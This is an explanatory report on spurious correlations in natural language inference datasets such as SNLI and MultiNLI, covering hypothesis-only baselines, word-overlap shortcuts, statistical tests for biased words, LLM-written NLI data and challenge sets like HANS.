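# Spurious correlations in natural language inference models and the effect of training-set size

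## The NLI task, its datasets and the question of data quantity

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Older papers often call it recognising textual entailment. Each example has two sentences, the premise and the hypothesis, and a label for the relation between them. The label is *entailment* if the hypothesis must be true when the premise is true, *contradiction* if it must be false, and *neutral* if it could be either. An NLI model takes the two sentences as input and predicts the label.

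Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, explained the task to their annotators with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field" and one hypothesis for each label:

| Hypothesis | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| There are animals outdoors. | entailment | Dogs are animals and a field is outdoors. |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | neutral | The dogs may or may not be puppies, and there may or may not be a stick. |
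| The pets are sitting on a couch. | contradiction | The dogs cannot run and sit at the same time. |

The contradiction label depends on the assumption that both sentences describe the same scene. Bowman and colleagues give the example of one sentence saying a boat sank in the Pacific Ocean and another saying a boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean. The sentences contradict each other if they refer to the same boat, but the right label is neutral if they may refer to different boats. Anyone building an NLI dataset has to choose a convention for such cases, and a model that has learned one convention can score lower on a dataset that follows another.

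NLI became a common test of language understanding because it seems to isolate that ability. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017), in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, argued that a system can succeed at NLI by representing what the sentences mean, including their quantifiers, tenses and references, without solving any other hard machine learning problem. A high score would then be good evidence of understanding, provided that the data offer no easier way to predict the label.

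### SNLI and MultiNLI

Neural networks need many labelled examples, and before 2015 NLI had few. The hand-labelled sets from the Recognising Textual Entailment challenges held fewer than a thousand examples each, and the later SICK set had 4,500 for training. Bowman and colleagues built the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI) to be about a hundred times larger than anything comparable.

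The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) corpus takes nearly all its premises from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 captions for about 30,000 photographs. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, wrote the hypotheses. A worker saw a caption without its photograph and wrote three new captions: one that was definitely true of the photograph, one that might be true, and one that was definitely false. These became the entailment, neutral and contradiction hypotheses. The corpus has 550,152 pairs for training, 10,000 for development (choosing a model's settings) and 10,000 for testing.

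Since every SNLI premise describes a visible scene, the sentences are short and rarely involve belief, time or possibility. Williams and colleagues built the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MultiNLI or MNLI) by repeating the procedure with ten genres of text, including fiction, government documents, travel guides and telephone conversations. Its 392,702 training pairs come from five of these genres, while the development and test sets each contain 2,000 pairs from every genre. The *matched* test score covers the five training genres, and the *mismatched* score covers the other five.

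For both corpora, the researchers asked four more workers to label each development and test pair, and took the majority of the five labels as correct. All five labels agreed for about 58% of the checked pairs, and no label got three votes for about 2%. Most training pairs were not checked this way and have only the label that the original worker had in mind when writing the hypothesis.

Workers wrote one hypothesis per label for each premise, so the labels are almost equally common, and a model that always gives the same answer scores only about 34% to 37%. The workers also knew the label before they wrote each hypothesis, and a person who has to write hundreds of false sentences will tend to write them in similar ways. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) named the resulting patterns annotation artefacts in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*.

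Both corpora remain in use. The benchmarks for large language models in *Lost in Inference* (2024) include the SNLI and MultiNLI development sets.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and zero-shot use

The first neural models for these datasets started with ready-made word vectors and learned the rest from the labelled pairs. One of them, the Enhanced Sequential Inference Model (ESIM), reached 72.3% on the matched MultiNLI test in experiments by Williams and colleagues. Later models learn first from large amounts of ordinary text without NLI labels (*pretraining*) and then from labelled examples of the task (*fine-tuning*).

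In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) describe the version of this method that much NLI research relies on. During pretraining, they hid 15% of the word pieces in each text and trained the network to predict them from the words on both sides. They also trained it to judge whether one sentence followed another in the source. The pretraining text was about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia.

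Fine-tuning for NLI then goes as follows. The premise and the hypothesis enter the network as a single sequence, with a special marker at the front and another between the two sentences. The network computes a vector for every position. Only the vector at the front marker, *C*, goes on to a small output layer, which has a weight matrix *W* with one row for each label. The probabilities of the three labels are

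softmax(*C W*ᵀ),

where softmax is the function that turns three scores into positive numbers with a sum of one. Training adjusts the weights to make the correct label more probable. The matrix *W* is the only new part, but fine-tuning changes all the other weights too, 110 million of them in the smaller BERT model and 340 million in the larger. Devlin and colleagues went through the labelled data three times. The larger model reached 86.7% on matched MultiNLI, 4.6 percentage points above the best earlier system in their comparison.

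The amount of pretraining text and the number of labelled fine-tuning examples can vary independently. RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, has the same architecture but was pretrained on roughly 160 gigabytes of text, compared with 16 for BERT, according to *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020). A researcher can fine-tune both models on the same MultiNLI pairs, or fine-tune one of them on a tenth of the pairs. In this report, *training-set size* means the number of labelled NLI examples used in fine-tuning, not the amount of pretraining text.

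BERT and RoBERTa are *encoders*, which can use the words on both sides of a position to compute its vector. Most large language models are autoregressive *decoders*, which predict each word from the words before it and can therefore write text. A decoder can also do a task without fine-tuning. In *zero-shot* use, the input contains an instruction and the two sentences, and the model writes its answer. In *few-shot* use, the input also contains some solved examples. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) typically used 10 to 100 examples to test GPT-3. Neither method changes the model's weights.

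Brown and colleagues list avoiding spurious correlations as one possible advantage of zero-shot use, except for correlations that are common in the pretraining text. A zero-shot model has not been fine-tuned on a dataset such as MultiNLI, so it could not learn that dataset's peculiarities that way. Its pretraining data may still have included some of the examples, because text from the web can contain published test data, a problem that Brown and colleagues investigated for GPT-3.

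Encoders are older and mostly smaller than the decoders that now get most of the attention, but they are still used. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) reports that BERT's smaller version had 90 million downloads in March 2025 alone. Weller, Ricci and colleagues trained encoders and decoders on the same text with the same recipe, changing only the direction of attention and the prediction task. On MultiNLI, an encoder with 150 million parameters scored 89.2%, while a decoder with 400 million scored 88.2%. An encoder is therefore still a sensible choice for classification with a small model, and findings about how encoders learn from NLI data have practical use.

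### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

In many entailment examples, most or all of the words of the hypothesis also occur in the premise. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, give this pair:

- Premise: The judge was paid by the actor.
- Hypothesis: The actor paid the judge.

The label is entailment. A model could find it by working out who paid whom. It could also find it by checking that the words "actor", "paid" and "judge" are all in the premise. Exchanging the two people in the premise tells these methods apart:

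- Premise: The actor was paid by the judge.
- Hypothesis: The actor paid the judge.

The overlap is as high as before, but the premise no longer entails the hypothesis. A model that relies on overlap will label both pairs as entailment.

The link between high word overlap and the entailment label is a *spurious correlation*, meaning that it holds for most of the relevant training examples but is not part of the task. *Beyond Leaderboards* (Schlegel, Nenadic and Batista-Navarro, 2020) defines the term similarly, as a correlation that reflects the particular data and not the underlying task. A *shortcut* is the decision rule that a trained model follows when it relies on such a correlation, here "if the premise contains the words of the hypothesis, answer entailment". Some papers use one term for both the correlation in the dataset and the rule in the model (Tu and colleagues define spurious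 correlations as prediction rules), which can hide the fact that a dataset may contain a correlation that a given model does not use.

A *counterexample* is a training example whose label differs from the one the shortcut predicts. The second pair above would be one if it occurred in the training set. Tu and colleagues call such cases minority examples. In MultiNLI, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs in which the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis and the label is entailment, and 261 with the same overlap but another label. The shortcut is therefore right on 89% of these pairs.

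A model can therefore follow the shortcut and still look accurate. The 261 counterexamples make up less than 0.1% of the MultiNLI training set, so a model that got all of them wrong and everything else right would have a training accuracy above 99.9%. A test set from the same source will have a similar mixture, so these errors will barely lower test accuracy either.

*In-distribution accuracy* is accuracy on held-out data collected in the same way as the training data, and *out-of-distribution accuracy* is accuracy on data collected differently. A suitable out-of-distribution test for the overlap shortcut would contain many pairs like the second one above. McCoy and colleagues built such a test set, called HANS.

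Test sets differ from the training data to varying degrees. An ESIM model trained on MultiNLI scored 72.3% on the matched test set and 72.1% on the mismatched one. The mismatched set takes its premises from genres absent from the training data, but workers wrote its hypotheses by the same procedure, so patterns caused by that procedure can still be present. The same model scored 60.7% on SNLI, compared with 86.7% for an ESIM model trained on SNLI.

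Accuracy can fall on new data for reasons other than a shortcut, such as unfamiliar vocabulary or a different labelling convention. When Bowman and colleagues tested an SNLI-trained network on SICK, it scored only 46.7% and labelled more neutral pairs as contradictions than as neutral. They suggested that the two projects may have presented the labelling task slightly differently. To attribute an error to word overlap, a researcher needs test pairs in which overlap points to the wrong label and little else has changed.

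### The question of data quantity

More training data usually raises in-distribution accuracy. Bowman and colleagues trained several models on increasing portions of SNLI and found that the better ones were still improving at the full size of the training set. They expected a larger corpus to improve accuracy further.

The same experiment also provided early evidence of what a model learns from very little data. With 100 training examples, a simple classifier that used word pairs already outperformed one that used only general measures such as sentence length and word overlap. Its strongest features were associations such as "playing" in the premise with "outside" in the hypothesis. This is a good guess for photo captions, because most of the scenes are outdoors, but playing does not entail being outside. Training on the full dataset did not eliminate this type of error. All the models in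 the study predicted entailment when the premise described a German shepherd biting a man and the hypothesis was "A man bit a dog".

More training data could either weaken or strengthen a model's reliance on a shortcut. Suppose MultiNLI had ten times as many pairs, collected by the same method and in the same proportions. The 2,158 full-overlap pairs with the label entailment would become 21,580, and the 261 counterexamples would become 2,610. The shortcut would be right exactly as often as before, but the model would train on ten times as many examples of both kinds, perhaps including enough counterexamples to learn what distinguishes them. The larger dataset would therefore reduce reliance on the shortcut if what a model learns depends on the absolute number of counterexamples, but would change little or increase that reliance if it depends on their proportion.

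In practice, adding examples to a dataset tends to change its composition as well as its size. Williams and colleagues trained ESIM on MultiNLI together with a sample of SNLI, drawing a new 15% of SNLI for each pass through the data. The added examples raised accuracy on SNLI from 60.7% to 79.7%, but accuracy on matched MultiNLI barely changed, from 72.3% to 72.4%. The number of examples alone would therefore have been a poor predictor of the result.

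Published findings support four answers to how more labelled data affects a model's reliance on shortcuts. These answers are not mutually exclusive, and some papers contain evidence for more than one.

- More task data teaches the shortcut, because most of the added examples agree with it.
- More task data weakens the shortcut, because a larger sample contains more counterexamples from which the model can learn.
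- The composition of the training set matters more than its size, so that a small change in which examples it contains can do more than a large increase in their number.
- The choice of pretrained model matters more than the amount of task data, because pretraining largely determines what a model can learn from the examples it gets.

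## Regularities in crowd-written NLI data

An NLI label describes a relation between two sentences, so the hypothesis alone should reveal little about it. "The pets are sitting on a couch" contradicts a caption about dogs running through a field, but follows from a caption about a cat and a dog sitting on a sofa. A *hypothesis-only model* is trained and tested without the premises. If it can still predict the labels, the hypotheses must contain clues to them.

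### Predicting labels without the premise

Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText on the hypotheses of SNLI and MultiNLI. FastText is a simple text classifier that uses words and pairs of adjacent words but otherwise ignores word order. Its test accuracy was far above that of always choosing the most frequent label:

| Test set | Most frequent label | fastText, hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
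| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MultiNLI matched | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MultiNLI mismatched | 35.2% | 52.3% |

Two other text classifiers gave similar results. Accuracy on MultiNLI was almost as high for unfamiliar genres as for familiar ones, which suggests that the clues come mainly from how workers wrote the hypotheses and less from each genre's subject matter.

Guessing would get about a third of the labels right, so an accuracy of 67% overstates the share of hypotheses that reveal their labels. If some hypotheses reveal their labels completely and the classifier guesses the rest, these scores imply that about 50% of the SNLI hypotheses and 31% of the matched MultiNLI hypotheses reveal their labels. The scores do not show whether a model that also has the premise relies on the same clues.

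### Words, lengths and writing habits

To find the clues, Gururangan and colleagues calculated the *pointwise mutual information* (PMI) between each word and each label in the training data:

PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

PMI compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would by chance. It is zero if the word provides no information about the label, and positive if the word makes the label more likely. A word that occurs only once always has a high PMI with its one label, so the researchers added 100 to the counts before calculating the probabilities (*add-100 smoothing*), which moves the PMI of rare words towards zero.

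Proebsting and Poliak (2025) analysed about a third of the SNLI training data in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*. The word "sleeping", for example, occurred 1,747 times in the hypotheses, and 84% of these, or about 1,467, were in contradictions. Since a third of all hypotheses are contradictions, the PMI without smoothing is log(0.84 ÷ 0.333) = 0.92, using natural logarithms. Smoothing adds 100 to the count for each of the three labels, which raises the contradiction count to 1,567 and the total to 2,047. The share therefore falls to 77% and the PMI to 0.83.

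The word "Humans" shows why smoothing matters. It occurred only 128 times, 95% of them in entailments. Its unsmoothed PMI of 1.05 is higher than that of "sleeping", but smoothing reduces it to 0.44.

Gururangan and colleagues inferred several writing habits from the words with the highest PMI:

| Label | Typical words | Probable habit |
|---|---|---|
| entailment | animal, instrument, outdoors, some, at least | Replace a specific word with a general one, or an exact number with a vague one |
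| neutral | tall, sad, first, favorite, because | Add a plausible detail, cause or purpose that the premise does not mention |
| contradiction | nobody, no, never, sleeping, naked | Negate something, or describe a state that excludes what the premise describes |

Crowd workers can save effort by reusing the same answers. A worker who has to contradict a caption about people playing football can write that the people are sleeping, which also contradicts captions about almost any other activity. The word "cat" is also associated with contradiction in SNLI, probably because many of the photographs show dogs and workers contradict the captions by changing the animal.

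Some of the patterns may also have come from the instructions. SNLI's annotators saw an example in which the entailed hypothesis contained "animals" and "outdoors", and the neutral one ended with a purpose, "to catch a stick". Both patterns are common in the hypotheses they wrote.

Hypothesis length is another clue to the label. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has 9 tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed hypotheses have 7 or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with at least 12 tokens are neutral, and about half of those with at most 5 are entailments. This may be because workers tend to add details for neutral hypotheses and remove them for entailed ones. Length is less informative in MultiNLI, possibly because its genres vary more.

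Gururangan and colleagues point out that even the most informative words are not very frequent, so the classifier's accuracy must come from many small clues. The artefact lies in how often these clues occur with each label; they do not make any individual example wrong. "Nobody is outside", for instance, is a valid contradiction of a caption about a crowd in a park.

### Which datasets have the problem

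Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, applied the same test to ten datasets. Their classifier was a neural network that reads the hypothesis in both directions and combines the results into a single vector. They also grouped the datasets by origin: *elicited*, where people wrote the hypotheses; *judged*, where people only labelled pairs that researchers had assembled automatically; and *recast*, where researchers converted data from other language tasks with little human involvement.

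The table lists the datasets by size. The scores are test accuracies, except for MultiNLI, where they are for the matched development set.

| Dataset | Origin | Pairs | Most frequent label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | elicited | 550,000 | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI | elicited | 425,000 | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| Semantic Proto-Roles (SPR) | recast | 150,000 | 65.4% | 86.6% |
| FrameNet Plus (FN+) | recast | 150,000 | 57.5% | 61.1% |
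| JOCI | judged | 30,000 | 57.3% | 62.6% |
| SciTail | judged | 25,000 | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| SICK | judged | 10,000 | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| Multiple Premise Entailment (MPE) | judged | 10,000 | 42.4% | 42.4% |
| Add-one RTE | judged | 5,000 | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Definite Pronoun Resolution (DPR) | recast | 3,400 | 50.0% | 50.0% |

On six datasets, the hypothesis-only model beat a baseline that always predicts the most frequent label. Its relative gains over that baseline were largest on the two elicited datasets. But each of the other groups includes both datasets where the model beat the baseline and datasets where it did not, and Poliak and colleagues concluded that there was no general trend by method of construction.

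Every affected dataset has at least 25,000 pairs, and every unaffected one has at most 10,000. The small datasets may therefore contain clues that the network had too few examples to learn. Dataset size cannot be the whole explanation, because the words in MPE are less informative than those in SNLI. The most frequent word on Poliak and colleagues' list for contradictions in MPE, "sitting", appears with that label 51% of the time, compared with 88% for "sleeping" in SNLI. In DPR, the two hypotheses made from a premise differ only in which noun replaces a pronoun, so most of their words occur equally often with both labels.

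The clues also differ between the affected datasets. In FN+, an automatic system had replaced words in existing sentences, sometimes producing errors such as "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues examined samples of 50 hypotheses that the model had labelled correctly. Of the entailed hypotheses, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of those not entailed. The model could apparently use bad grammar as a sign of non-entailment.

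Many of the clues in SPR are facts about the world. A typical hypothesis states that something in the premise was sentient, and a model can correctly accept this for "experts" and reject it for "the campaign" without reading the premise. Poliak and colleagues treat this as a different kind of bias, because using such knowledge to understand language is not strictly wrong. A high hypothesis-only score therefore shows that the premise is often unnecessary, but finding out why requires examining the examples.

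### Word overlap between the sentences

A hypothesis-only model cannot detect a regularity that involves both sentences, such as word overlap. Rajaee, Yaghoobzadeh and Pilehvar (2022), in *Looking at the Overlooked*, define overlap as the share of the hypothesis's words that also occur in the premise:

overlap = |*h* ∩ *p*| / |*h*|

For example, SNLI pairs the premise "Two men in wheelchairs are reaching in the air for a basketball" with a hypothesis that replaces "men" with "women". Eleven of the hypothesis's twelve words also occur in the premise, an overlap of 0.92, but the premise does not entail the hypothesis.

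Hypotheses that share most of their words with the premise are usually entailments, because annotators can easily write something that must be true by deleting words from the premise. Gururangan and colleagues found that the premise contains every word of the hypothesis in 8.8% of SNLI's entailments but in only 0.2% of its neutral and contradictory examples. Since the labels are equally common, about 96% of the hypotheses with full overlap are entailments, but such hypotheses make up only about 3% of the dataset.

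McCoy and colleagues counted the full overlap described earlier and two stricter forms in MultiNLI. A *subsequence* is a hypothesis whose words appear consecutively and in the same order in the premise. A *constituent* is a subsequence that is also a complete grammatical unit of the premise, such as a clause.

| Form of overlap | Pairs labelled entailment | Pairs with another label | Share labelled entailment |
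|---|---|---|---|
| All words in the premise | 2,158 | 261 | 89% |
| Subsequence | 1,274 | 72 | 95% |
| Constituent | 1,004 | 58 | 95% |

Each row includes the rows below it. The 261 counterexamples may also be less useful for training than their number suggests, because in 133 of them the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could label these correctly by learning a second shortcut, that a negation only in the premise means contradiction, and still rely on overlap everywhere else.

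Low word overlap also helps predict the label. Rajaee and colleagues found that it is associated with the neutral and contradiction labels in both SNLI and MultiNLI. But it is no more reliable than high overlap as a rule for assigning labels. For example, "A couple sits in the grass" entails "People are outside", though the sentences have no words in common.

*Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) confirms that word overlap and hypothesis-only clues are separate problems by comparing deliberately biased classifiers on HANS, McCoy and colleagues' test set for the overlap shortcut. A classifier with hand-designed overlap features identified none of the non-entailed pairs. A hypothesis-only classifier did only slightly worse on HANS than on ordinary test data, because it could not use overlap. A dataset that passes the hypothesis-only test can therefore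 still have a strong overlap regularity.

### A statistical test for biased words

PMI measures how strongly a word is associated with a label, but a high value may be due to chance if the word is rare. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) proposed a significance test that accounts for word frequency. Its null hypothesis is that no single word provides any information about the label, so in SNLI, which has three labels, each word should occur with each label a third of the time. They call a task that meets this condition a *competency problem*. They argue that language understanding depends on how words combine, so a fair test of it should not reward a model for relying on single words.

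The test statistic for a word and a label is

z = (*p̂* − *p*₀) / √( *p*₀(1 − *p*₀) / *n* ),

where *n* is the number of times the word occurs, *p̂* is the share of these occurrences that have the label, and *p*₀ is the expected share, here 1/3. The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation, which becomes smaller as *n* increases.

Suppose that 45% of a word's occurrences are in contradictions. With 100 occurrences, the denominator of z is 0.047, so z is 0.117 ÷ 0.047, or about 2.5. With 10,000 occurrences, the denominator is 0.0047 and z is about 25. Gardner and colleagues used a significance level of 0.01, divided by the 28,000 words in the SNLI vocabulary to allow for the number of tests, which requires a z of about 5. Their test would therefore detect this bias with 10,000 occurrences but not with 100.

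| Occurrences | PMI of a word with 45% contradictions | z | Smallest share the test would detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 2.5 | 57% |
| 1,000 | 0.30 | 7.8 | 41% |
| 10,000 | 0.30 | 24.7 | 36% |

The test and PMI can rank words very differently. "Humans", with 128 occurrences, has a z of about 15, while "sleeping" has a z of about 45. The hypothetical word with 10,000 occurrences has a higher z than "Humans", though its PMI is less than a third as high. In SNLI, Gardner and colleagues found that "for" and "to" had the highest z for neutral, though few people would notice these words in a PMI ranking. Both are common in statements of purpose, one of the habits Gururangan and colleagues described.

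Gardner and colleagues also modelled how a bias persists as a dataset grows. Imagine a task with two labels, A and B, and a word that should occur equally often with each. A writer thinks of examples containing the word, keeps all those with label A, but rejects a proportion *r* of those with label B. Out of every 100 ideas, 50 examples with label A and 50(1 − *r*) with label B remain. The share with label A is therefore

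50 / (50 + 50(1 − *r*)) = 1 / (2 − *r*).

If the writer rejects half of the B examples, two thirds of the remaining examples have label A. This expected share does not depend on the size of the dataset, so collecting more examples in the same way brings the observed share closer to two thirds, not to one half.

Gardner and colleagues conclude that larger datasets will deviate more and more from a competency problem. But they define an artefact as a statistically significant deviation, so a larger dataset can have more artefacts even when the bias is no stronger, because the test has more power to detect it. A random sample of 24% of SNLI had far fewer artefacts than the full dataset, though there is no reason to think that its writers were less biased.

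Hiring more workers could reduce a bias if their habits differ, since the differences would tend to cancel out. Gardner and colleagues expect this to help only partly, because workers who read the same instructions or share the same culture will share some habits.

### Objections to the null hypothesis

Other researchers accept the test but question whether every deviation from the null hypothesis is a fault in the data. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses a toy language of restaurant reviews to show how unlikely the null hypothesis is. Under that hypothesis, no single word in sentences like "The pizza was delicious" predicts whether a review is positive. This would require half of the positive reviews and half of the negative ones to contain a negation, so people would have to write "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was delicious". A larger grammar would add more conditions,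 and realistic text would almost never meet them all.

Gardner and colleagues can answer that they never expected ordinary text to meet their condition. They accept that "amazing" will be more common in positive film reviews, but want to remove such correlations from a test of understanding. Eisenstein also found, however, that the condition does not identify the words that matter. Even in his perfectly balanced language, changing "was" to "wasn't" reverses the meaning of a review, although neither word predicts the label by itself. He concluded that finding the harmful correlations requires knowing the task.

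In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) argue that a word can be necessary for an NLI label without being sufficient for it. Their example pairs the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time" with the hypothesis "The differential will not grow". Removing "not" would remove the contradiction, but many sentences with "not" contradict nothing, so a model should consider the word together with the rest of the sentence. They say the same of word overlap, because replacing a shared word with an unrelated one usually changes an entailment to another label.

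Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, object that there is no reason to consider only single words. In a training set where "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative, each word occurs once with each label, so the set satisfies the null hypothesis. A model could still memorise the pairs and then classify "not very good" as positive because it contains "very good". Removing the correlations for all combinations of words would solve this but leave nothing to learn.

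The z-statistic still measures how reliably a word predicts a label, but these objections show that a high value is not enough to call the word an artefact. There must also be reason to think that the correlation comes from how people made the dataset. The case is strong for "cat", which contradicts nothing in particular. It is mixed for "not", which can change the correct label but is also an easy choice for a worker who needs a false sentence. According to *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), negation is associated with contradiction in crowdsourced data but not in text that people produce under more natural conditions, so at least part of that correlation seems to be an artefact.

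### NLI data written by language models

A language model can now write hypotheses more cheaply than crowd workers can. Proebsting and Poliak gave GPT-4, Llama-2 70b and Mistral 7b nearly the same instructions that SNLI's workers had received, along with a third of the training premises. Each model produced 133,629 training pairs. The researchers then fine-tuned BERT on the hypotheses alone. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, an earlier version of the study, give its accuracy for every combination of training and test data:

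| Trained on hypotheses from | Tested on SNLI | Tested on Llama-2 | Tested on Mistral | Tested on GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
| Llama-2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

Labels were easier to predict from machine-written hypotheses alone than from human-written ones. Poor labelling cannot explain the result for GPT-4, because the researchers agreed with 94% of the labels in the 300 GPT-4 pairs they checked, compared with 93% for SNLI. The classifier trained on SNLI did better on GPT-4's hypotheses than on SNLI's own, which suggests that GPT-4 follows many of the same patterns as crowd workers but more consistently.

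Proebsting and Poliak found that the phrase "swimming in a pool" occurred more than 10,000 times in the training hypotheses GPT-4 wrote, nearly always in a contradiction. Since GPT-4 wrote 44,543 contradictions, the phrase must be in roughly a fifth of them. A simple classifier that could use only ten words scored above 60% on each of the machine-written datasets, but on SNLI it barely did better than always guessing the most frequent label.

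Some of the patterns in the models' hypotheses resemble those in the crowd workers', such as general words for entailment and negation for contradiction. The models may have learned these from SNLI if it was in their pretraining data, but they did not copy its sentences directly. Their hypotheses had an average word overlap of only about 0.2 with the corresponding SNLI hypotheses, where 1 means identical sets of words. Other patterns probably came from the prompt. For example, "someone" and "catch" are signs of a neutral hypothesis in Llama-2's data, and both words were in the prompt's example of a neutral hypothesis.

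The experiment tested unfiltered output from one prompt, so it cannot show how biased a carefully produced dataset would be. The models also wrote the hypotheses for each premise separately, with no record of their earlier answers, so they could not have followed the instruction SNLI's workers had not to reuse the same sentence. Some of the repetition may therefore be avoidable.

Filtering can reduce such regularities, but it may have to remove many examples. *SEA-NLI* (2026), which introduces a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, tests its data with a rule that uses only word overlap. The rule predicts entailment for the highest overlap, contradiction for the middle range and neutral for the lowest. It was right for 57.0% of examples before filtering and 54.1% after. Its accuracy fell to 39.7% only on a separate hard set.

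## How reliance on shortcuts is measured

A high hypothesis-only score does not show that a model trained on both sentences uses the clues in the hypotheses. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, compare this to teaching a person with examples that contain accidental clues. The person may still learn the task properly when the examples include the premises, even though they would have to rely on the clues if they saw only the hypotheses.

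### Editing the premise

Srikanth and Rudinger fine-tuned the smaller version of RoBERTa on SNLI. It scored 70% with the hypothesis alone and 91% with both sentences. To test whether the full model could override clues in the hypothesis, they selected test examples that either the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based classifier had labelled correctly, then rewrote each premise by hand so that the same hypothesis needed a different label.

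The hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts a premise about a girl walking an ox in a green field. In the edited premise, the ox carries her through the Sahara, so the label becomes entailment. A model that used only the hypothesis would give the same answer for both premises and be wrong at least once.

There were 300 edited SNLI examples, 50 for each possible change of label:

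| Original label | New label | RoBERTa's accuracy after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| entailment | neutral | 76% |
| entailment | contradiction | 76% |
| neutral | entailment | 42% |
| neutral | contradiction | 78% |
| contradiction | entailment | 90% |
| contradiction | neutral | 78% |

RoBERTa's average accuracy is 73%, compared with 16% for a fastText classifier that also had both sentences. RoBERTa must therefore have used the premise in most cases. The paper describes the accuracy as consistently above 70%, but it was not above 70% for pairs changed from neutral to entailment. The model often still answered "neutral" for these pairs, as it would if clues in the hypothesis still influenced it. With 50 examples, the 95% margin of error for this score is about 14 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference from the other rows.

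The experiment covers one pretrained model and does not include MultiNLI, and the scores are the best of five training runs. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) reports that models trained on full inputs may still rely on part of the input, depending on the task and the dataset. A high hypothesis-only score therefore suggests that a full model could rely on the hypothesis alone, but the full model has to be tested to find out whether it does.

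### Easy and hard subsets

Another test takes less work because it uses examples already in the dataset. Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI and MultiNLI test sets using their hypothesis-only fastText classifier. The *easy subset* contains the examples it labelled correctly, and the *hard subset* contains the rest. They then trained three NLI models on the full training sets and scored them on each subset. The models were ESIM, the Decomposable Attention model, which matches words between the sentences but ignores word order, and the Densely Interactive Inference Network (DIIN).

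| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI matched, all | MultiNLI matched, easy | MultiNLI matched, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

All three models did much worse on the hard subsets, and Gururangan and colleagues concluded that they relied heavily on artefacts in the hypotheses. The scores are consistent with this, but the size of the drop does not show how much the models relied on artefacts, because ambiguous or wrongly labelled examples are likely to end up in the hard subsets and would be difficult even for a model that used no shortcuts.

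Lucky guesses, by contrast, make the gap smaller. If, as before, some hypotheses reveal their labels completely and fastText guesses the rest, about a quarter of the easy SNLI examples and two fifths of the easy matched MultiNLI examples would be in the easy subset only because fastText guessed correctly.

The hard subset also contains artefacts. It consists only of examples that the classifier gets wrong, so the clues that the classifier uses are misleading there. Gururangan and colleagues warn that removing easy examples can create new artefacts. For example, removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word mostly in neutral and entailed hypotheses, and a model could learn that association instead.

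### HANS

Testing for the word-overlap shortcut requires a *challenge set*, which is a test set built so that a known shortcut gives wrong answers on some or all of it. HANS, the set that McCoy and colleagues built, targets three shortcuts, one for each form of overlap they had counted in MultiNLI:

| Shortcut: predict entailment if the hypothesis is ... | Pair where it is right | Pair where it is wrong |
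|---|---|---|
| made of words from the premise (*lexical overlap*) | The authors were supported by the tourists. → The tourists supported the authors. | The senators mentioned the artist. → The artist mentioned the senators. |
| a continuous part of the premise (*subsequence*) | Happy professors mentioned the lawyer. → Professors mentioned the lawyer. | The managers near the scientist resigned. → The scientist resigned. |
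| a complete grammatical unit of the premise (*constituent*) | Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors. → The banker ran. | Unless the senators ran, the professors recommended the doctor. → The senators ran. |

The examples in HANS come from templates, which are sentence patterns with slots for nouns, verbs and other words. The template for the senators and the artist is "The N₁ V the N₂ → The N₂ V the N₁". Each shortcut has five templates for entailed pairs and five for non-entailed pairs. There are 1,000 examples from each of the 30 templates, or 30,000 pairs in total. The lexical overlap pairs exclude subsequences, and the subsequence pairs exclude constituents, so the researchers could score the three shortcuts separately.

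McCoy and colleagues also tried to rule out other reasons for errors. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, since a model could reject "The book read the student" without using the premise. They used a verb only if it appeared at least 50 times in the MultiNLI training set in each grammatical pattern the test required. A model trained on MultiNLI would therefore have had training examples of "believe" followed by a noun and of "believe" followed by a clause.

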